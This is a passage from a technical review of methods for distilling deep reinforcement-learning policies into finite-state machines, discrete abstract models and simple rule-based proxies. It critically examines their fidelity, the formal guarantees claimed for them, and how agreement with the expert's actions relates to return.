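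The Atari scores did not change, but single states of the minimal machines now covered frames that a person would see as unrelated. One state of the Ms. Pac-Man machine covers a frame from early in the game, with most of the pellets left, and one from near the end, with few left. It also covers two frames from the middle, one with no ghost nearby and one with a ghost about to catch Pac-Man. A state of the Boxing machine covers frames in which the player is landing a punch, taking one, and standing well away from the opponent.

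Nothing in the minimisation discourages such mergers. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) defines two Moore machines as equivalent if they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. The inputs are arbitrary symbols, so renaming them all would not change the result. Whether a ghost is near matters only if it changes the present action or a later one. Gaps in the table make it even easier for states to count as equivalent. For example, the first and last cells of the dark corridor share a state only because the record stops at the goal.

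Minimising also changes how much a policy appears to rely on the screen. The full Pong machine is a chain of states with no decision points. Each state leads to only one other, so the machine can run without using the screen. The minimal machine has only three states, too few to record a position in that chain, so its next action must depend on the screen, and all three states are decision points.

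Bowling shows the same trade-off between memory and observation. Koul and colleagues' machine had at least 24 states and one symbol, while one of Danesh and colleagues' had five states and 19 symbols, and both scored 60. The experts were trained separately and may have differed. But in a deterministic game, the time and the frame can each be inferred from the other, so a machine can choose its actions using either one. A minimal machine is therefore poor evidence of which one the expert used, and this weakens the conclusion that the Pong expert did not use memory.

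In Lunar Lander, minimising the machine reduced the return from 204.9 to 147, and from 180.4 to 165 with a smaller feature code, probably because the minimal machine is equivalent to the original only on the transitions recorded in the table. Lunar Lander episodes vary, so new ones produce combinations of state and symbol that the table lacks, and merging states filled those gaps arbitrarily. In an Atari game without randomness, play repeats the recorded episodes exactly and never reaches a gap.

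### Reductions that keep the decision points

Danesh and colleagues leave the full machine intact and simplify the way it is drawn:

- They replace a sequence of states without branches by a single arrow marked with its length.
- If the machine goes round a loop only once in passing, they unroll the loop into a sequence.
- They combine parallel arrows between the same two states into one.
- They collapse the periods at the start and end of a game in which actions have no effect. A person has to mark where these periods are.

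This simplification doesn't change the policy's behaviour. It often shrinks the diagram by orders of magnitude, leaving mostly decision points. In Bowling, a machine with 630 states had only five decision points.

To find out what a decision depends on, the researchers take two frames that lead to different branches and calculate how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the frames' codes. In one Pong machine, the policy reached the main decision point once per rally and chose among three loops. The frames behind two of the branches were almost identical. The ball's starting position differs slightly between odd and even rounds, and the network was responding to that difference, which has no apparent value for winning the point.

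This suggested that many branches might be accidents of training. The researchers compare such a branch to a driver choosing between two equally good routes by whether the temperature is odd or even. Functional pruning tests each branch by removing it.

1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch.
2. At a decision point, remove the least-used branch. Whenever the machine would have taken it, send it down the most-used branch instead.
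3. Run the changed machine and measure its return.
4. If the return has fallen by more than a set tolerance, restore the branch. Otherwise leave it out.
5. Repeat with the next branch, and then at the next decision point.

This resembles the pruning that Ringer and Tokic apply to trees. It can change the machine's actions, so it gives up action fidelity to get the same return with fewer decisions.

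In all seven Atari games, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score, including all 102 in Space Invaders. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score rose by 20 points. Each pruned machine plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen. The result also held for experts trained with R2D2, a more recent algorithm, including one that scored about 381,000 points in Seaquest, compared with 2,580 for the original expert. The sequences can be long, as in Breakout, where the pruned machine still has 2,365 states.

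The control tasks, which involve randomness, gave different results. In Lunar Lander, pruning removed only 19 of 249 decision points, so the observations evidently matter. CartPole and Acrobot each kept two decision points, which were understandable. The CartPole machine pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right until the velocity and angle together trigger a switch back. The Acrobot machine alternates between two torques to build the momentum needed to swing up a two-link arm. The minimal Acrobot machine has only three states, but every state connects to every other, and Danesh and colleagues could not find a clear description of how it works.

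### What a perfect score shows in a deterministic game

If a game has no randomness and always starts the same way, anyone can record a deterministic expert's actions, replay them blindly and get the same score. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that such action sequences must exist, but reply that a trained network need not have learned one, and that their networks had learned policies with branches. Pruning adds to this by showing that the machine could take the same branch every time without losing points.

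But they also conclude that the Atari policies did not use observations in strategically useful ways, which pruning cannot show. The pruned machine always plays the same game, so the number of elapsed steps determines everything on the screen. Even an expert that could return any ball in Pong would reduce to a fixed sequence of actions in this test. The Pong policy's response to odd and even rounds is better evidence of a useless distinction, but it concerns only one decision point.

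In the lit corridor without wind, the expert and the fixed sequence "walk, walk, walk, jump, walk" have perfect action agreement and equal returns, so no test there can distinguish them. If a gust of wind holds the walker in cell 2 for one step, the expert still jumps in cell 4 because it sees the cell number. The fixed sequence jumps in cell 3, then walks in cell 4 and falls into the gap.

Researchers had already recognised this weakness in Atari benchmarks. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposed sticky actions, under which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. *First return, then explore* (2020) uses a repeat probability of 25%. At that rate, ten actions in a row all go through as chosen about 6% of the time, so a memorised sequence soon stops fitting the game. *Dopamine* (2018) reports that sticky actions typically lower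 scores, but the networks tested there still learned to play.

The small Atari machines all come from games without randomness. When Danesh and colleagues tried their approach on Atari games with randomness, the sequences of states from different episodes overlapped only slightly. They suggest that the autoencoders and reductions may not be good enough, or that the networks may really store a large number of fixed patterns and follow whichever is nearest to the current situation. If the second explanation is right, a compact and faithful machine may not exist for these experts.

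Deciding between these would require comparing the expert and the machine away from the recorded path, which neither paper does. One way is to query the network with *L\**, a classic algorithm for learning automata that chooses its own input sequences and so can fill gaps in the table. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extends this approach to networks whose outputs go beyond accepting or rejecting a string. For Atari, however, an arbitrary sequence of frames may be one that the game can never produce. Another way is to change the game, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) does by running trained Atari agents, without retraining them, on versions with altered colours or simpler play. An engineer could run an expert and its machine on the same altered versions and measure how often they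 choose the same action.

### Small controllers in environments with randomness

Later work has mostly moved to models that include random events and let a program compute the machine's expected return exactly. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapted quantized bottleneck insertion to this setting. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) also describes a simpler alternative, which groups the recorded hidden states with a standard clustering algorithm.

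Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues identify three weaknesses in the original method in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The number of possible memory codes grows exponentially with the number of units, the memory cannot update at random, and passing gradients through the rounding step makes the gradients biased. Their network outputs a probability for each of a chosen number of memory states, and they train it to predict the expert's actions in recorded runs.

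They also use Mealy machines, in which the action depends on both the memory state and the latest observation. A memoryless policy, such as the one in Koul and colleagues' Pong machine, therefore needs one state instead of three.

With only three memory states, their controllers came close to the recurrent experts on seven tasks. One task, with 158,000 possible observations, was to reach a target while evading a pursuer. The expert succeeded in 85% of simulated runs, and the controller had a computed success probability of 84%. In a drone task, the figures were 61% and 58%. These results are stronger evidence for small memories than the Atari scores, because random events make it harder for a fixed sequence of actions to succeed. However, they compare only returns, not how often the controller and expert choose the same action. The controllers are also less compact than the number of memory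 states suggests. Each state needs an action distribution for every observation, so the full table for the evasion task would have about 474,000 rows.

Three states were not always enough. When one policy had to work in thousands of variants of a task, the performance gap between expert and controller widened as the expert improved. Hudák and colleagues trained the same extraction network without limiting it to finitely many memory states, and it matched the expert, so the gap came from the finite memory rather than a failure of training.

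Li, Xu and colleagues found that the smallest sufficient memory can also be hard to learn directly. On a task that requires three bits of memory, or eight states, none of 24 training runs learned to keep the necessary information when exactly eight codes were available, but 23 did when 24 codes were available. This supports Koul and colleagues' approach of learning a machine with many spare states and then minimising it.

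*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extracts Mealy machines whose states correspond to phases of a robotics task, such as grasping or aligning. Its version of *L\** cannot query an expert, so it searches recorded runs and leaves out combinations that never occurred, as Koul and colleagues' table does. The machine supplies an average action for each transition, and a second network reads the full observation and adds a correction. On a peg-insertion task, the combined policy succeeded in 85.6% of trials, compared with 86.7% for the expert. But the combined policy can still respond to any detail of the observation, so its success doesn't show that the phases alone determine what the expert does.

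## Discrete models of the environment learned together with the proxy policy

The cart-pole proofs for decision trees relied on known equations of motion. When the equations are unknown, an engineer can estimate an abstract model from recorded runs, but that model can be badly wrong even when the proxy copies the expert perfectly, as the corridor's two-state model was. Some methods therefore learn the abstract states and the transitions between them together, so that training favours groups of states whose successors are easy to predict. Some of these methods also learn the proxy in the same process and measure the model's remaining error to bound how far off its predictions can be.

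### Planning with a deep Q-network's estimates

*Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference*, by Biza, Platt and colleagues, starts from a deep Q-network as the expert. Its abstract states must predict both the expert's estimated return for every action and the next abstract state. Biza and colleagues argue that abstract states that predict only the expert's actions, like those of DIBS, are not useful for planning in new tasks.

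An encoder network maps each ground state to a short vector of real numbers, and a linear layer predicts the expert's estimates from that vector. The abstract states are clusters of these vectors, and the number of clusters is chosen beforehand. For each action, a table gives the probability of moving from one cluster to another. Training adjusts the encoder, the clusters and the tables together. The training objective penalises poor predictions of the expert's estimates, and it also penalises pairs of successive vectors that are improbable under the tables. Biza and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions including deterministic transitions, every optimum of this objective is a bisimulation.

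The tables and a reward function form a small decision process that value iteration can solve. This worked well in short tasks. In a simulated 4 by 4 grid where a gripper moves objects, a model learned from stacking two objects could also be used to plan how to place them in a row or on a diagonal. The resulting policies succeeded within 20 steps in about 98% of attempts.

The method did much worse on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games that can last for hundreds of steps. Biza and colleagues built two proxies on the same abstract states. One averages the expert's estimates over the ground states in each abstract state and takes the action with the highest average. The other chooses its action by running value iteration in the learned model.

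| Game | Expert | Averaged estimates | Planned in the model | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 14 | 19.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Space Invaders | 55 | 20.5 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Freeway | 54 | 36.2 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| Asterix | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In Breakout, a policy over the abstract states matched the expert's return, but planning in the model over the same states did barely better than random play, so the fault must lie in the model and not in the grouping of states. In Asterix both proxies failed, so the grouping had probably lost something essential. Planning worked only in Freeway, which may need little planning, since in the full Atari version a machine that always moves up matches its expert.

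Nothing in this method warns an engineer in advance that the Breakout model is useless for planning.

### Binary codes, a model and a proxy

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, add a measure of the model's error. They assume an environment with continuous states and unknown dynamics, which an engineer can explore only by running a policy in it. The engineer also supplies labels, which are yes-or-no properties of a ground state that matter for safety or success, such as "the pole leans too far". The method then trains several neural networks together:

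- The encoder φ turns each ground state into a string of bits, and each distinct string is an abstract state. Some of the bits copy the labels, and the network sets the rest.
- The abstract model gives the probability of each next string, and the expected reward, for every string and action.
- The proxy gives action probabilities for each string.
- A decoder reconstructs the ground state from the string. Only training needs it.
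- If actions are continuous, another network translates each of a few abstract actions into a real one, such as a motor torque.

For CartPole, the strings have nine bits, which makes 512 abstract states. Three bits are labels that record whether the cart is too far out, whether the pole leans too far and whether the episode has ended. The network learns the other six. Because φ copies the labels, it can never group a safe state with an unsafe one.

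The expert generates the training data. For each recorded transition, the loss is the sum of two terms, the distortion and the rate. The distortion is high when the next state, the expert's action and the reward are hard to reconstruct from the strings. The proxy learns from this term because it has to predict the expert's action. The rate is the KL divergence between the string that φ assigns to the next state and the model's prediction of it. Their sum is an upper bound on how improbable the recorded runs are under the model. During training, the strings contain numbers between 0 and 1, which are rounded to bits afterwards.

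### Two losses and their estimates

Two losses measure the quality of the finished model. Both are averages over the proxy's visited states. The reward loss is the average gap between the true reward and the model's:

L_R = E |R(s,a) − R̄(φ(s),a)|.

The transition loss compares the true probability P that the next ground state falls in abstract state g with the model's probability P̄:

L_P = E [½ Σ_g |P(g|s,a) − P̄(g|φ(s),a)|].

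The expression in square brackets is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of abstract states. It ranges from 0 to 1.

In the corridor with the groups "walk" and "jump", the model predicts that every "walk" cell leads to "walk" with probability ½, "jump" with probability ¼ and the goal with probability ¼. The distance from the true transition is 0.5 for cells 1 and 2, 0.75 for cells 3 and 5, and 0 for cell 4. The average over the five cells is L_P = 0.5, and the same calculation for rewards gives L_R = 0.3. Both would be zero for an exact bisimulation.

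In a continuous environment, nobody can measure P(g|s,a) directly, because a run almost never visits the same ground state twice. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on L_P. At each step, they subtract from 1 the probability that the model assigned to the abstract state that came next, and then they average the results. A transition loss of 0.40 means that the model assigned an average probability of 60% to the abstract state that came next.

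This upper bound can be much too high when the environment is random. If the next abstract state depends on a fair coin and the model correctly gives each outcome a probability of ½, the true loss is 0 but the estimate is ½. Delgrange and colleagues suggest that the true loss will often be lower than their estimates. In a deterministic environment, however, the estimate equals the true loss, because only one next state is possible. CartPole is deterministic apart from its random starting positions, so nearly all of its estimated loss is real error.

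The number of steps needed does not depend on the size of the state space. For both estimates to be within ε of their targets with probability at least 1 − δ, the proxy has to run for

T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps. With their choice of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, this comes to about 33,400. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent samples. The proof treats successive steps as independent draws, although consecutive states of a moving cart are nearly identical, so a single run of that length gives less certainty than the formula promises.

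### From the losses to a guarantee

The guarantee concerns properties such as "the proxy reaches an unsafe state before the episode ends". Delgrange and colleagues discount these as they would a reward, so an event that first happens after t steps counts as γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. Δ is the average gap, over the states the proxy visits, between the true discounted probability of the event and the one computed from the abstract model.

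The gap has two causes. After one step, the proxy is in a new ground state where the model's forecast may again be wrong. The average gap there is also Δ, because over a long run the next states have the same distribution as the current ones. The model may also have predicted the wrong abstract state. This happens to the extent of L_P, and it can change the forecast by at most 1. Both effects arrive one step later, so

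Δ ≤ γΔ + γL_P, and therefore Δ ≤ γL_P/(1 − γ).

The same bound applies to a bisimulation distance between each ground state and its abstract state. This distance is the largest difference between two states in the value of any discounted property from a broad family of logical formulas, and it is zero only if the states are bisimilar. When the properties include rewards, the bound also depends on L_R.

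The argument is deliberately pessimistic because it counts every wrong prediction of the abstract state as the full error of 1, even if the predicted and actual states behave almost identically. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the bound is 4.5, whereas the model's average error in the discounted chance of reaching the goal is about 0.13.

A further bound is meant to show that any two ground states with the same string behave alike. It multiplies the average bound by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is the share of time that the proxy spends in s. This makes sense if there are finitely many ground states, but in a continuous environment each single state usually has probability zero, so the bound is infinite and gives no guarantee for any particular pair.

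### Why the strings collapse

Minimizing the rate favors learned bits that are easy to predict. If φ sets these bits identically for every ground state, the model can predict them with certainty and they add nothing to the rate. In CartPole, training with an ordinary replay buffer left only two abstract states in use, and training without any of the countermeasures to this collapse left only one.

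A collapsed model can have an almost perfect guarantee. Its transition loss is close to zero, so its forecasts for its proxy are accurate, but that proxy does almost the same thing everywhere. The loss measures only how well the model describes the proxy, so the proxy's return needs a separate check.

To prevent the collapse, Delgrange and colleagues sample transitions from rarely used abstract states more often, add a bonus for using many different strings, and give the rate zero weight at the start of training. They then slowly reduce the bonus while returning the rate to full weight. This works, but it is slow. In CartPole, the encoder assigned strings almost at random for the first 400,000 training steps before it began to learn something useful.

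### Comparing whole distributions of transitions

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, replace the KL divergence with the optimal transport distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into another, where each movement is measured as the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. A prediction that puts the pole slightly off its true angle therefore counts as nearly right, whereas the KL divergence ignores how far off a prediction is.

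One of the two distributions consists of the transitions that the expert produces in the real environment, each with its state, action, reward and next state. The other consists of the transitions that the proxy produces in the abstract model, decoded back into real states and actions. Computing the distance between them directly is hard, so training minimises

reconstruction error + L_R + β(W + L_P),

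with L_R and L_P measured here on the expert's visited states. The transition regulariser L_P teaches the model where each action leads. The steady-state regulariser W turns the policy over abstract states into a copy of the expert. It compares the mix of abstract states and actions that the expert produces in the real environment with the mix that the proxy produces when it runs in the model indefinitely. Two additional networks estimate W and L_P by learning to tell samples of the two distributions apart.

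The new objective avoids the collapse because it constrains only the overall mix of strings. The older rate applied to each ground state separately, so it pushed each one towards a string that was easy to predict.

The 2023 version also predicts the bits in sequence, each depending on the ones before it. The earlier model treated them as independent, which can produce impossible states. In an example from the paper, a system moves to a goal with probability ½ and to each of two unsafe states with probability ¼. One bit marks the goal and another marks unsafe states, so each is on half the time. A model with independent bits therefore assigns probability ¼ to a state that is both a goal and unsafe, which never occurs.

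### Why the expert has no guarantee

The expert reads the full ground state and may act differently in two ground states with the same string. The abstract model contains only the string, which isn't enough to determine the expert's next action. Following the expert through the model would require running the real environment alongside it, so nothing could be computed from the model alone. The proxy chooses its actions from the string alone, so the proxy and the model together form a complete Markov chain that a program can analyse.

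The bounds also require the losses to be measured on the states the proxy visits, but training measures them on the states the expert visits. Delgrange and colleagues therefore run the trained proxy in the real environment and estimate the losses again.

An engineer who wants to rely on the result must deploy the proxy instead of the expert. Similar returns do not show that the result holds for the expert, because two policies with equal returns may fail in different situations. Applying the result to the expert would require a bound on how often the two policies choose different actions, and neither paper reports how often their actions agree.

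### Results on five control tasks

Both versions distilled deep Q-networks on CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, and networks with continuous actions on LunarLander and Pendulum. The proxies eventually matched the experts' returns, and some from the Wasserstein version did slightly better. The Wasserstein version distilled policies up to ten times faster than the variational version, apparently measured in training steps. Its proxies generally reached the expert's return early in training, while those from the variational version sometimes needed the whole training run.

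For each task, Delgrange and colleagues chose the proxy with the best balance between return and losses, then used value iteration to compute its chance of failure in the abstract model. In CartPole, failure means reaching an unsafe position or angle. In MountainCar, Acrobot and LunarLander, it means ending the episode without reaching the goal or landing safely, and in Pendulum it means ending the episode outside the safe region. The table also lists the bound γL_P/(1 − γ), using their discount factor of γ = 0.99.

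| Task | Abstract states | Transition loss | Bound on the average error | Computed failure probability (discounted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

The failure probabilities are small partly because they are discounted. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 200 counts as 0.13 of a failure. The CartPole figure could therefore mean anything from a 3% chance of failing immediately to a 24% chance of failing at the end of a 200-step episode. The effect may be stronger in Acrobot, where an episode fails only by running out of time. If that happens at the usual limit of 500 steps, Acrobot's figure of 0.002 corresponds to a failure in about one episode in three. The right conversion is uncertain because the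 abstract model doesn't record elapsed time and may end episodes earlier.

### What the bound certifies

A bound of 40 on the error in a probability rules nothing out, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The same is true of the bounds for the other four tasks. The paper measures probabilities from 0 to 1, rather than on a scale such as 0 to 1/(1 − γ), where 40 out of 100 would mean something. Its definitions give the event a reward of 1 − γ at every step after it has happened, and these rewards add up to exactly 1. The bisimulation distance for labels also has a maximum of 1.

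The bound for returns is no better. It is (L_R + γK·L_P)/(1 − γ), where K limits how much the model's predicted return can vary between abstract states. After rescaling, rewards lie between −½ and ½, so returns lie between −50 and 50 and K can be as large as 50. For CartPole, the bound is nearly 2,000, although two returns can differ by at most 100.

The 2021 paper reports transition losses of 0.2 to 0.6 and calls them upper bounds on the bisimulation distance and the difference in value, but it omits the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. The 2023 paper likewise argues that its guarantees make the probabilities in the model close to the real ones. That would follow if the losses were small compared with 1 − γ, but they are 13 to 65 times as large.

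The losses would have to be far smaller to give a meaningful guarantee at γ = 0.99. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.05 requires a transition loss of about 0.0005. Even a measured loss of zero would not be enough at the published precision, because a margin of 0.01 in the estimate adds 0.99 to the bound. Reducing that margin to about 0.0005 would take about 13 million steps.

The bound also applies to an average over visited states, while the failure probabilities in the table are for the start of an episode. If an episode lasts 200 steps, only about one in 200 visited states is a starting state, so a guarantee for the start alone could be 200 times weaker.

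With the measured losses, the bound falls below 1 only if γ is less than about 0.71 for CartPole or 0.88 for LunarLander. Discount factors this low give weight mainly to the next four steps in CartPole and the next nine in LunarLander. This fits the results of Biza and colleagues, whose learned models were good enough for tasks of under ten steps but mostly failed in long games.

Simple testing does better on the same data. The 33,400 steps used to estimate the losses amount to about 167 full CartPole episodes. If these episodes are independent, the share that fail estimates the true failure probability to within 0.13 with 99.5% confidence, without any abstract model.

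The models may still be fairly accurate, since the argument behind the bound is so pessimistic. Delgrange and colleagues compared the proxy's discounted return in the real environment with the return computed from the model. The two differed by 3.7 in CartPole and by at most 4.3 in any task, out of a possible 100. This is decent evidence that the model predicts average performance roughly correctly, though it could still be inaccurate for rare failures. An engineer could use the model to find abstract states from which failure looks likely, and then start simulated runs there.

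### Does distillation remove fragile behaviour?

Delgrange and colleagues claim that distillation can remove some of the expert's non-robust behaviour. A neural network may react differently to two nearly identical situations for no good reason, whereas the proxy must treat all ground states with the same string alike. Their evidence is that some proxies outperformed their experts. Biza and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Breakout, where the compressed policy scored 19 and the expert 14, but the compressed policy's score had a standard deviation of 11 over ten learned abstractions.

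The mechanism is plausible inside a group, because small changes to the input have no effect there. But at the border between two groups, a tiny change can flip a bit and switch the action abruptly, whereas an expert with continuous actions might adjust smoothly. The bounds also don't show that the grouped states are alike. A higher return can have other causes too. Delgrange and colleagues picked each proxy in the table partly for its return, and a proxy that differs from its expert will sometimes be better.

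They also interpret failed distillation as a sign that the expert was not robust, and report that noise-sensitive policies for simulated robots were laborious to distil. If they also interpret success as a sign that distillation removed fragile behaviour, no outcome counts against the claim. A failure could equally mean that there were too few abstract states. A fairer test would add the same noise to the inputs of the expert and the proxy and compare how much return each loses, but the published comparisons use only undisturbed runs.

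## When copying the expert's actions and matching its score come apart

Most of the work described so far reports either a proxy's return or how often the proxy chooses the expert's action. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure both on the same proxies, and the two measures sometimes rank the proxies in opposite orders.

### High agreement with a low score, and the reverse

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) copied Atari experts into decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions. They extended SILVER, an earlier method for tasks with two actions, to Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and Road Runner, which has 18.

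1. A convolutional network turns a stack of four frames into 16 numbers, or features.
2. They run the expert for 1,000 episodes and compute the Shapley value of each feature in the recorded states. This quantity from game theory measures how much the feature contributes to the expert's choice, averaged over the combinations of other features that could already be known.
3. They sort the states by their Shapley values into as many clusters as there are actions.
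4. For each pair of clusters, they pick the state that comes closest to being equally far from both centres. Nine clusters give 36 of these boundary states, and 18 clusters give 153.
5. They query the expert for its action in each boundary state and fit the proxy to the answers.

The original SILVER inferred actions from the clusters, which is ambiguous when a state lies near several of them. Querying the expert removes this ambiguity, but a Ms. Pac-Man proxy still learns from only 36 examples. The selection of these examples also ignores how often the expert visits a state and how much its action there matters. φ still includes the convolutional network.

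One of the Ms. Pac-Man experts was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient algorithm. The logistic regression distilled from it chose the same action as the expert in 82.9% of states but scored noticeably worse. In Road Runner, a tree distilled from a deep Q-network chose the same action as the network in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher.

These two results come from different games and experts. The successor method allows a closer comparison. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped the boundary states and fitted each proxy to all the states the expert visited in 1,000 episodes. The table gives each proxy's return as a percentage of its expert's.

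| Task | Expert | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Deep Q-network | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner | Deep Q-network | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
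| LunarLander | Deep Q-network | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

In the last row, the tree agreed with the expert in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%. This time both policies copied the same expert on the same task, but the tree earned less than half the expert's return, while the logistic regression earned almost twice the expert's return. Measuring returns relative to the expert's may exaggerate the difference, because Qian and colleagues count this expert among their weaker ones, and a small return doubles with few extra points.

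Linear regression did badly because it predicts an action's number and rounds the result. If the expert chooses action 2 in half of a set of similar states and action 8 in the other half, it predicts action 5, which may be unrelated to either.

The table leaves out the A2C experts for the two Atari games, which took the same action at every step. A single-leaf tree agrees with such an expert 100% of the time, so agreement is hard to judge without knowing how often a constant action would match the expert.

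### What each disagreement costs

The performance-difference identity, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, connects disagreements to return exactly. Let the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) be the change in expected return if action a replaces the expert's choice once, in state s, and the expert acts from then on. If G is a policy's expected discounted return from the start, then

G(proxy) − G(expert) = E[A(s, proxy's action)] / (1 − γ),

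where the average runs over the proxy's visited states, with later visits discounted. The proof of VIPER's guarantee starts from an undiscounted form of the same identity.

For a deterministic expert, a state where both policies choose the same action adds nothing to the difference in score. A state where they disagree adds the advantage of the proxy's action, which is negative if that action is worse than the expert's, zero if it is equally good, and positive if it is better. The number of disagreements does not appear in the formula.

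Suppose a system has two states, calm and critical, with two actions in each. The next state is calm with probability 0.9 and critical with probability 0.1, regardless of the action, and the starting state has the same probabilities. The expert always acts correctly and gets a reward of 0. A wrong action gets a reward of −0.1 in the calm state and −10 in the critical one. With γ = 0.9, a proxy that copies the expert only in the calm state has 90% agreement, an average advantage of 0.1 × (−10) = −1, and a return 10 below the expert's. A proxy that copies the expert only in the critical state has 10% agreement, an average advantage of 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09, and a return 0.9 below the expert's.

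In this example, all the policies visit the same states. Suppose instead that a wrong action in the critical state also makes the next state critical. The proxy that errs in the critical state then never leaves it. Its agreement with the expert is still 90% over the states the expert visits, but only 47% over the states the proxy visits, and its loss grows from 10 to about 53.

The same effect occurs in practice in LunarLander. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distilled PPO experts into ordered lists of if-then rules, written in the programming language Prolog, that test whether a variable is above or below a threshold. Lists trained only on the expert's states agreed with the expert more often on held-out states as the number of available thresholds grew, but they crashed the lander at every setting, with returns between −467 and −240. Adding states that the lists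 reached, as DAgger does, raised the return to 155 with the finest thresholds, compared with 221 for the expert.

Disagreeing with the expert can also have little effect on the score. In DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, rule lists agreed with the expert in 90.7% of held-out states and comparable decision trees in about 98.7%. Both did about as well as the expert, even on grids smaller and larger than the training grid. The rules call a built-in shortest-path search, which is part of φ and solves much of the task. Many of the disagreements may therefore have been between equally short routes.

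In KeyDoor, a similar task with 16,944 reachable states, Garrido-Merchán could calculate every term of the identity. A standard worst-case bound limits the difference in return to 2·R_max·ε/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward and ε is how often the proxy disagrees with the expert in the states the expert visits. For fully trained experts, ε was about 5% and the bound was about 990, but the actual difference was 0.07, in the proxy's favour. A bound that uses the true advantages where the policies disagree also gave 0.07. It relies on the identity with the two policies exchanged, so it needs the expert's visited states and the proxy's values. The calculation requires a complete model of the task, which is rarely available for the experts people want to distil.

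### Training on the cost of mistakes

VIPER already favours states where the worst action would greatly reduce the reward. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, used the advantage of every action instead, so the student policy is not penalised for confusing two good actions, even if a third would be disastrous.

The identity can't serve directly as a training objective on recorded data, because it needs the states that the finished proxy will visit. Dispoto and colleagues substitute the expert's visited states and subtract a penalty for the substitution. For rewards between 0 and 1, their guarantee is

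G(proxy) ≥ G(expert) + A_total − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³).

A_total is the discounted sum of the advantages of the proxy's actions along the expert's runs. D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in the state where they differ most. It ranges from 0 for identical policies to 2.

The guarantee is of little practical use. At γ = 0.99 the penalty is 495,000·D², while no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.014. But D is 2 if a deterministic proxy disagrees with a deterministic expert in even one state.

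The training objective keeps the guarantee's two terms, a reward for advantage and a penalty for differing from the expert, but replaces D² with a sum of squared differences in action probabilities. It also gives the penalty far less weight. At γ = 0.99, the guarantee would weight the penalty several thousand times as heavily as the average advantage per step, whereas the control experiments used weights of 0.01 and 0.001. The theorem does not cover the method at these settings, so the method has to be justified by its results.

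The proxy is a softmax regression, which calculates a linear score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. It learns from a few recorded runs of the expert and the expert's Q-value estimates for every action. Unlike DAgger and VIPER, the method needs no further queries to the expert, which helps when only a fixed dataset exists. However, it cannot correct mistakes in states that only the proxy reaches.

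One experiment deliberately included equivalent actions. The task was to balance a pole on a cart using 100 numbered actions, which the simulator converted into forces through two full periods of a sine wave. Most forces therefore corresponded to about four actions, and the expert's choice among them was arbitrary. Adding the advantage term to plain imitation raised the average return and reduced variation across six random seeds.

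In Mountain Car with 50 actions, plain imitation was enough because small errors do little harm there. In the third test, the proxy distilled from a trading policy with many inputs mostly followed one rule: buy when the volume of buy orders at the best price exceeds that of sell orders, and sell short when it is smaller. In a simulation without transaction costs, this rule captured much of the expert's profit.

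Value estimates can also guide the choice of abstract states. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, start with one linear controller for the whole state space. In each round, they look for states that are far from the centre of their region and for which the expert's estimate of Q for the simpler policy's action is lowest. They cluster these states and give each cluster its own region and linear controller.

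However, a low Q may reflect a bad situation rather than a bad action. When a pole is already falling, Q is low even if the proxy takes the same action as the expert, so the method may add regions where extra regions can't help. Ranking states by advantage would avoid this.

### A power grid and a balancing pole

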